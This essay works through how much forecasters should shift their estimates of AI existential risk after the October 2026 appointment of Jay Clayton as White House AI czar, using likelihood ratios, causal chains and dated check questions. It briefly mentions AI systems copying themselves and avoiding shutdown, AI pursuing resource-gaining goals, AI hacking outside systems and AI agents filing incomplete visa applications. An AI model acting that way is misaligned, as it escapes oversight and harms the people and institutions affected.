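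The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points. The estimate of the worried member of that pair, alias Yael, would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% if the evaluator found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. Weighted by how likely Yael thought each answer was, the average change was just under five points. A forecaster who moves by five points because of an appointment is treating it as about as informative as the evaluator's finding would be to Yael.

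Several of the questions were about policy. The table gives the worried group's median answers. The last column shows the result of the earlier formula for surprise.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Fall if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An enforced international agreement to pause AI research for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 12.1 points |
| AI regulation | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 6.3 points |
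| An international AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 3.9 points |
| A US rule that requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 0 points |

The international body would need a budget above $20 million and would need to convince AI safety organisations that it understood existential risk. Even so, people already very worried about AI expected it to lower their estimate by less than four percentage points. Appointing an adviser who might one day help create such a body should lower the estimate by much less. Among the sceptics, none of the four events changed the estimate by more than 0.04 percentage points, or 400 microdooms.

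These figures are rough. Each is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions, though they spent about an hour on the one about regulation. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants' answers combined what a policy would cause with what its adoption would reveal. A government might require testing only after something alarming had happened, so the zero in the last row could be a real benefit offset by the bad news that prompted the policy.

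No newer panel seems to have published estimates of extinction risk that depend on whether a government adopts a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel of experts, and one of its early results is easy to misread. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario and later corrected the wording. The two are different, because a person could be certain that 23% of a panel will choose an answer and still be sure the answer is wrong. It therefore helps to read the question a panel answered before comparing its figure with a P(doom).

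### Questions that resolve within months

Nobody can check in a year's time whether an appointment lowered the risk of extinction, but it is possible to check whether the official did what the forecaster expected. For a new AI adviser, a forecaster might ask:

- Will the adviser's office issue a rule by 31 December that requires companies to test their most powerful models before release?
- Will the office have at least 40 full-time technical staff by then?
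- Will the next budget give it more than $50 million?
- Will any company delay a model because of what the office found?

Markets can handle questions like these because the bets pay out soon and the winners will still be alive to collect. The forecaster should give each question two probabilities, one with the appointee (A) in the job and one with the runner-up (B). Suppose a rule that would lower the risk by five percentage points has a 70% chance of being adopted under A and a 60% chance under B. Choosing A over B then lowers the risk by half a percentage point through that rule.

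The forecaster also needs to say in advance how each answer would change their estimate. Suppose someone's P(doom) has fallen from 30% to 25% because of the appointment. They give the rule a 70% chance and would put the risk at 23.5% with it and 28.5% without it, which averages out at 25%. If December passes without a rule, they should raise their estimate by 3.5 points. If they wouldn't raise it, the fall must have had another reason, and they should write a question about that.

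The 2023 panel illustrates two flaws a question can have. One question was whether researchers would show that AI models pursue goals such as gaining resources, which both sides considered important. But the typical participant in each group said the answer would not change their estimate at all. One participant complained that everything depended on who was judging, and another thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce. The answer to "Will the office take safety seriously?" would also depend on who was judging, and "Will the office publish a report?" is a poor test because a report is easy to produce.

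Several good answers may reflect a single success, such as a large budget that pays for both the staff and the testing rule, so the forecaster should not count them as separate evidence. The forecaster could also mistake activity for safety, since an office can hire 40 people and issue a rule that changes nothing. For this reason, the list includes a question about whether a company delayed a model.

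### Grading the case for Trump

The forum post *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* tried to grade some arguments from before the 2024 election. They came from Sam Hammond, the economist whose argument about AI came up earlier, and the writers Richard Ngo and Richard Hanania.

Hanania's case was the easiest to grade because he had put a number on part of his claim. He argued that Trump's tariffs would not be high enough to outweigh his other pro-market policies, and created a Manifold market on whether the average US tariff would reach 6% in any quarter of 2025. The highest figure in Trump's first term had been 3.5%. Three months into the second term, Hanania wrote that voting for Trump had been a mistake. The review concluded that he was basically wrong, but that the markets had been wrong too.

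On election day, the price on Hanania's market implied a 35% chance of reaching 6%, while the price on a very similar market at Kalshi, another betting site, implied 60%. Because prices for almost the same event differed by 25 points, a five-point movement in either would have been weak evidence of anything. Both questions would also resolve within about a year, so these markets should have been far more reliable than any market on 2050.

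The other two cases were harder to grade. Ngo had speculated that Silicon Valley would become the core of the Republican Party over five to ten years. The review called his hope for a government led by technologists wishful in hindsight, because Vivek Ramaswamy had already left the administration's cost-cutting team and Elon Musk was about to. But three months was too short to test Ngo's claim about the party. Hammond had said that AI safety was not a partisan issue, citing a poll in which 64% of Republicans backed the Biden executive order that Trump later repealed. The repeal counts against Hammond's optimism, though the poll measured voters' views and he had made no prediction about the order. Hammond himself said it was too soon to tell.

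A commenter complained that the review contained little evaluation beyond "it's too early to say". The reviewer replied that the aim was to grade the three cases only where there was new evidence, and to leave out what both sides had expected before the election. The same rule is right for grading a P(doom) shift, but it leaves very little to grade if the forecaster never said what they expected. Hammond and Ngo could have avoided this problem by making a few dated predictions, such as whether Trump would replace Biden's order with another safety policy within six months, or whether Musk would still have a government post after a year.

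## Working through the appointment of the White House AI czar in October 2026

Most of the dates for judging Jay Clayton's work as White House AI czar fall in 2027, so forecasters can still write down what they expect of him. "Czar" is an informal title for an official who coordinates policy across the US government. This section tests an invented claim, "Clayton's appointment lowered my P(doom) by five points." The events are real, but all the probabilities in the calculation are assumptions.

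### From promise to appointment

On 19 September 2026, Donald Trump said he would appoint an AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw this as an attempt to smooth over the industry's recent bad publicity. Press reports on 1 and 2 October named Jay Clayton. Sources told CBS News (*Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*) that he might remain director of national intelligence, the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Trump confirmed the choice on 4 October, and Clayton kept his intelligence post.

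Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the tech industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*. In Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He was mostly friendly to business but brought cases against crypto companies. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director in July 2026. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that in September he argued against a pause in AI development because other countries would continue theirs.

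His predecessor, the venture capitalist David Sacks, took the job at the start of Trump's second term and stepped down earlier in 2026, though he still advises the president. In September, Sacks backed the idea of a slowdown but told the heads of the AI companies that they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

Clayton leads a new group that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s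 ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the announcement set no timeline and did not specify the group's authority.

### The claim and its baselines

On 18 September, one forecaster put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by the end of 2050 at 10%, and another put it at 50%. The calculation shows how far each should have moved that estimate by the evening of 4 October, using only what was known by then.

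Trump had promised a czar before the press named Clayton, so the natural baseline is another czar leading the same group. Someone asking whether the post should exist would instead compare Clayton with having no czar. Sacks is the wrong baseline for either question because he had already left.

### What Clayton might cause

The causal chain here concerns one kind of choice, such as whether to order a company to stop training a dangerous model. The last link is a share of each forecaster's starting risk estimate, so both forecasters can use the same table.

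| Link | Low | Reason | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such a choice arises while he is czar | 0.2 | Sacks left before the presidential term was half over | 0.6 | Clayton could stay until January 2029, and AI systems have already hacked outside systems |
| His group decides it | 0.05 | It has no stated authority | 0.3 | The FTC chairman is a member, and the group reports directly to Trump |
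| He chooses better than another czar would, net of worse choices | 0.02 | Either would serve a president who rejects tighter regulation | 0.1 | He took crypto companies to court |
| The choice is carried out and lasts | 0.3 | A president can reverse it, as Trump did with Biden's order | 0.7 | A well-timed halt might need to last only a few months |
| Share of the risk removed | 10% | Other safeguards might have worked anyway | 30% | Nearly half of what all efforts together achieve on Christiano's figures |
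| Causal effect, starting from 10% | 0.00006 points | | 0.04 points | |
| Causal effect, starting from 50% | 0.0003 points | | 0.19 points | |

For the forecaster at 10%, that is about 0.6 to 380 microdooms. The net figures of 0.02 and 0.1 are low because nothing in Clayton's record shows how he would handle a dangerous model. His cases against crypto companies suggest he will act against an industry the president's supporters like, but those cases concerned fraud and securities law. He has also spoken against slowing AI down.

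He could also be worse than the alternative. If the net figure is −0.1 and the other inputs are high, his appointment raises the risk by 0.04 points for the first forecaster and 0.19 for the second.

Compared with having no czar, a net figure of 0.2 might be defensible, because an official whose job is to respond to AI incidents will sometimes act when nobody else would. That doubles the high estimates to about 0.08 and 0.38 points. But the White House also acted while the post was empty, reaching an accord with the leading AI companies five days before it had a czar.

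### What the choice revealed

The most important unknown is whether the administration is willing to impose binding safety rules on the leading AI companies before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Its earlier statements suggest that it isn't. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), said that government should partner with innovators and "not stifle them". Trump has since argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. The calculation therefore starts with a 15% chance that the administration is willing. It also assumes that the risk is 30% lower if the administration is willing, which for the first forecaster means 7.3% instead of 10.5%.

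The promise of a czar could have been mild evidence of willingness. If a willing administration would have made the promise with probability 0.6 and an unwilling one with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. If Gold was right that the purpose was better publicity, the ratio is 1.

The choice of Clayton is harder to interpret because he would be a sensible pick either for a president who expects to enforce rules or for one who sees AI mainly as a race with China. He is a former financial regulator and prosecutor, but he is also an intelligence chief who told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." The ratio could reasonably be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3.

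On the favourable readings, the chance that the administration is willing rises from 15% to 21% after the promise and to 26% after the choice of Clayton, so the administration is still much more likely to be unwilling. On the unfavourable readings, the chance stays at 15% after the promise and falls to 11% after the choice of Clayton.

### Dividing the news between three dates

Suppose both forecasters gave Clayton a 5% chance of getting the job before the press reports and 90% after them. About nine-tenths of any shift due to the choice of Clayton should then come on 1 and 2 October. The table adds his causal effect to what the news revealed. The favourable columns use the high causal estimate, and the unfavourable ones use an equally large harm. A minus sign means a fall in risk.

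| Date | News | 10% forecaster, favourable | 10% forecaster, unfavourable | 50% forecaster, favourable | 50% forecaster, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | There will be a czar | −0.19 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1–2 October | It will probably be Clayton | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| 4 October | It is Clayton | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | −0.37 | +0.16 | −1.8 | +0.8 |

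Anyone who followed the news should hardly have changed their estimate on 4 October, the day of the biggest headlines. The 19 September figures are based on the assumption that Trump was certain to keep his promise, so a forecaster who doubted it should make part of the September update in October instead.

### Other news from the same fortnight

The most important other news between 18 September and 5 October was the White House accord of 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with Trump, who called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. The companies promised to set up internal controls and teams to monitor their models, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Duball, in *White House,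 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

On the same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This change in wording should not have moved anybody's P(doom). Trump and Xi Jinping also held talks in late September and agreed that AI needed safeguards, and the heads of AI companies warned about their own technology throughout the month.

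The accord and the appointment provide some of the same information. Trump said he formed the task force after the accord, although he had announced plans for it earlier.

Suppose the first forecaster went from 10% to 9% over the two weeks. The promise of a czar and the choice of Clayton could account for at most 0.37 percentage points of that drop, so the rest needs another explanation.

### The range, and the input that drives it

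Leaving aside the other news, the forecaster who began at 10% should have been between 9.6% and 10.2% by the evening of 4 October, and the one who began at 50% should have been between 48.2% and 50.8%. These are outer limits, since they assume that every uncertain input is wrong in the same direction. About half of the favourable shift comes from the promise of a czar. Clayton's selection by itself justifies a change of between −0.18 and +0.16 points for the first forecaster, who could fairly report that it made no visible difference.

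The next table starts from the favourable case for the 10% forecaster and doubles one input at a time.

| What is doubled | From | To | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 0.37 points |
| Combined likelihood ratio of the promise and the choice | 1.95 | 3.9 | 0.85 points |
| Share of the risk that a willing administration removes | 30% | 60% | 0.73 points |
| Chance beforehand that the administration is willing | 15% | 30% | 0.55 points |
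| Clayton's causal effect | 0.04 points | 0.08 points | 0.40 points |

The likelihood ratio matters most, so two people who disagree about how far to move their estimates should spend much more time discussing what kind of administration would have picked Clayton than what he will do in the job.

Even certainty that the administration was willing would lower the first forecaster's estimate by only 2.7 points, so a five-point fall is impossible under these assumptions. The estimate of the forecaster at 50% could fall that far, but only if the promise and the choice together were about five times as probable from a willing administration as from an unwilling one. The ratio is lower than that, because an unwilling administration might well do both for publicity.

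### The two months since

Gold (2026) reported on 13 October, in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the task force's first action followed an Anthropic test that went wrong. Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

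At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Its report to Trump will cover the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. It also lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

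CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Sacks will lead a study of the risks and Michael's committee will design the system for reporting incidents. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement, so the task force has no enforcement power. According to the White House account of the meeting, in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

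The Justice Department has since set up a task force too, announced on 5 November. Its duties include organising AI prosecutions and advising on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

On 3 December, the White House and the companies that had signed the accord agreed on dates for carrying it out, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of its board should have met. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a date. Clayton was still chairing the task force at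 that point.

The charter gives Clayton a second way to affect the risk, because compulsory incident reporting is already on the group's agenda. Generous inputs are a 0.4 chance that the president or Congress follows the group's recommendation, a net 0.2 chance that Clayton recommends reporting when another czar would not have, and a 0.7 chance that the rule lasts. If the rule would remove 5% of the risk, this route adds 0.03 points to Clayton's causal effect for the first forecaster and 0.14 for the second. The total effect is then at most about 0.07 points for the first and 0.33 for the second.

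The midterm elections of 3 November complicate this, because Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), he has predicted that a bill on the most advanced models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it. But an analyst quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expects two years of confrontation and gridlock.

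The projected seat counts are consistent with both views. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. An AI safety law would therefore need some Republican votes to pass the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

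Clayton didn't cause any change in risk that came from the election, and the election may have made him less important. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate committee responsible for technology, wants compulsory incident reporting, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. If there is an even chance that Congress would require reporting regardless of who is czar, Clayton's estimated effect on risk through incident reporting halves. He could become more important if Trump relies on his advice about whether to sign a bill.

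Franzen (2026), in *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that the new majority can also block presidential nominees. That doesn't threaten Clayton, who is already confirmed, but it could make him harder to replace as intelligence director.

### The case for a larger fall

An optimist could say that Trump has started to change course and that Clayton is part of the reason. In June the administration promised not to stifle innovators. By October its czar was saying that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies were responsible for what their AI systems did, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected, and he was considering compulsory reporting. As intelligence director, he may also learn of threats before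 other advisers and can take them straight to the president.

Most of this happened after 4 October, so it can't justify a large shift on the day of the appointment. It might justify a later one, but the administration gave up little by making the statements, and the deadlines agreed in December have no penalties. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Trump wrote after the midterms that he was "100% in favor" of the technology. The visa applications had also embarrassed a government department, so even an administration with no interest in existential risk would have complained about them.

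### The case for a larger rise

A pessimist would point out that Trump created the group to keep America ahead in AI, and that its leaders include the head of intelligence and the Pentagon's head of research. Officials with those jobs may treat AI as a weapon and hide accidents from the public. If China responds by speeding up, the risk rises in both countries. Clayton also rejects a pause, whereas Sacks had at least supported the idea of slowing down.

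This could all be true and still justify only a small update, because Trump's wish to beat China was already known and any other czar he picked would probably have shared it. Sacks differs less from Clayton than he seems to, because he wanted the companies to slow down by themselves, and he is still involved. For Clayton's appointment to justify a rise of several points, he would have to push the government into a much faster race than another czar would have. Evidence of this might be a recommendation to weaken the safety testing of military AI or to keep serious accidents secret.

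### Dates that should change the estimate

The middle of the calculated range for the administration's willingness is about 18%. Each row in this table starts from that figure and shows how the forecaster who began at 10% should respond to an event. The brackets give the event's assumed probabilities under a willing and an unwilling administration.

| Date | Event | If it happens | If it doesn't |
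|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | All six companies have hired outside auditors (0.9, 0.8) | −0.06 | +0.25 |
| 31 January 2027 | All six have published their minimum standards for internal controls (0.5, 0.3) | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| 12 February 2027 | The task force has recommended compulsory incident reporting (0.7, 0.3) | −0.50 | +0.30 |
| 30 June 2027 | Trump has signed a law with binding safety rules for the most advanced models (0.35, 0) | −2.6 | +0.17 |
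| 31 December 2027 | The FTC or the Justice Department has taken a leading AI company to court over a safety incident (0.5, 0.15) | −0.76 | +0.21 |

The forecaster shouldn't add the rows together, because one event can make another more likely. The figures cover only the evidence each event would provide and exclude its effects.

The estimate should barely move if all six companies hire auditors on time. But a missed deadline would be a bad sign, because the companies and the White House chose the date themselves less than a month before.

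### What would make the office matter more

The power to license advanced AI models would raise the estimate of Clayton's causal effect more than anything else. He would have a decision to make on every new model, so the first link in the chain would rise from 0.6 to nearly 1. The chance that his office decides might rise from 0.3 to 0.9. With the other high inputs unchanged, his effect would be five times as large, at 0.19 points for the forecaster who began at 10% and 0.95 for the one who began at 50%. If he also had a record of being much stricter than the likely alternatives, with a net figure of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the effects would be 0.57 and 2.8 points, respectively.

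Other reforms would have a smaller effect. Protecting the office's decisions from reversal, so that they last with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, would raise the high estimate for the first forecaster from 0.038 to 0.049 points. More money and technical staff would help Clayton recognise a dangerous model, but he would still have to persuade somebody else to stop it.

Congress might give the licensing power to another body. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can be sold. If Congress created one, the choice of its director could affect the risk far more than the choice of czar.
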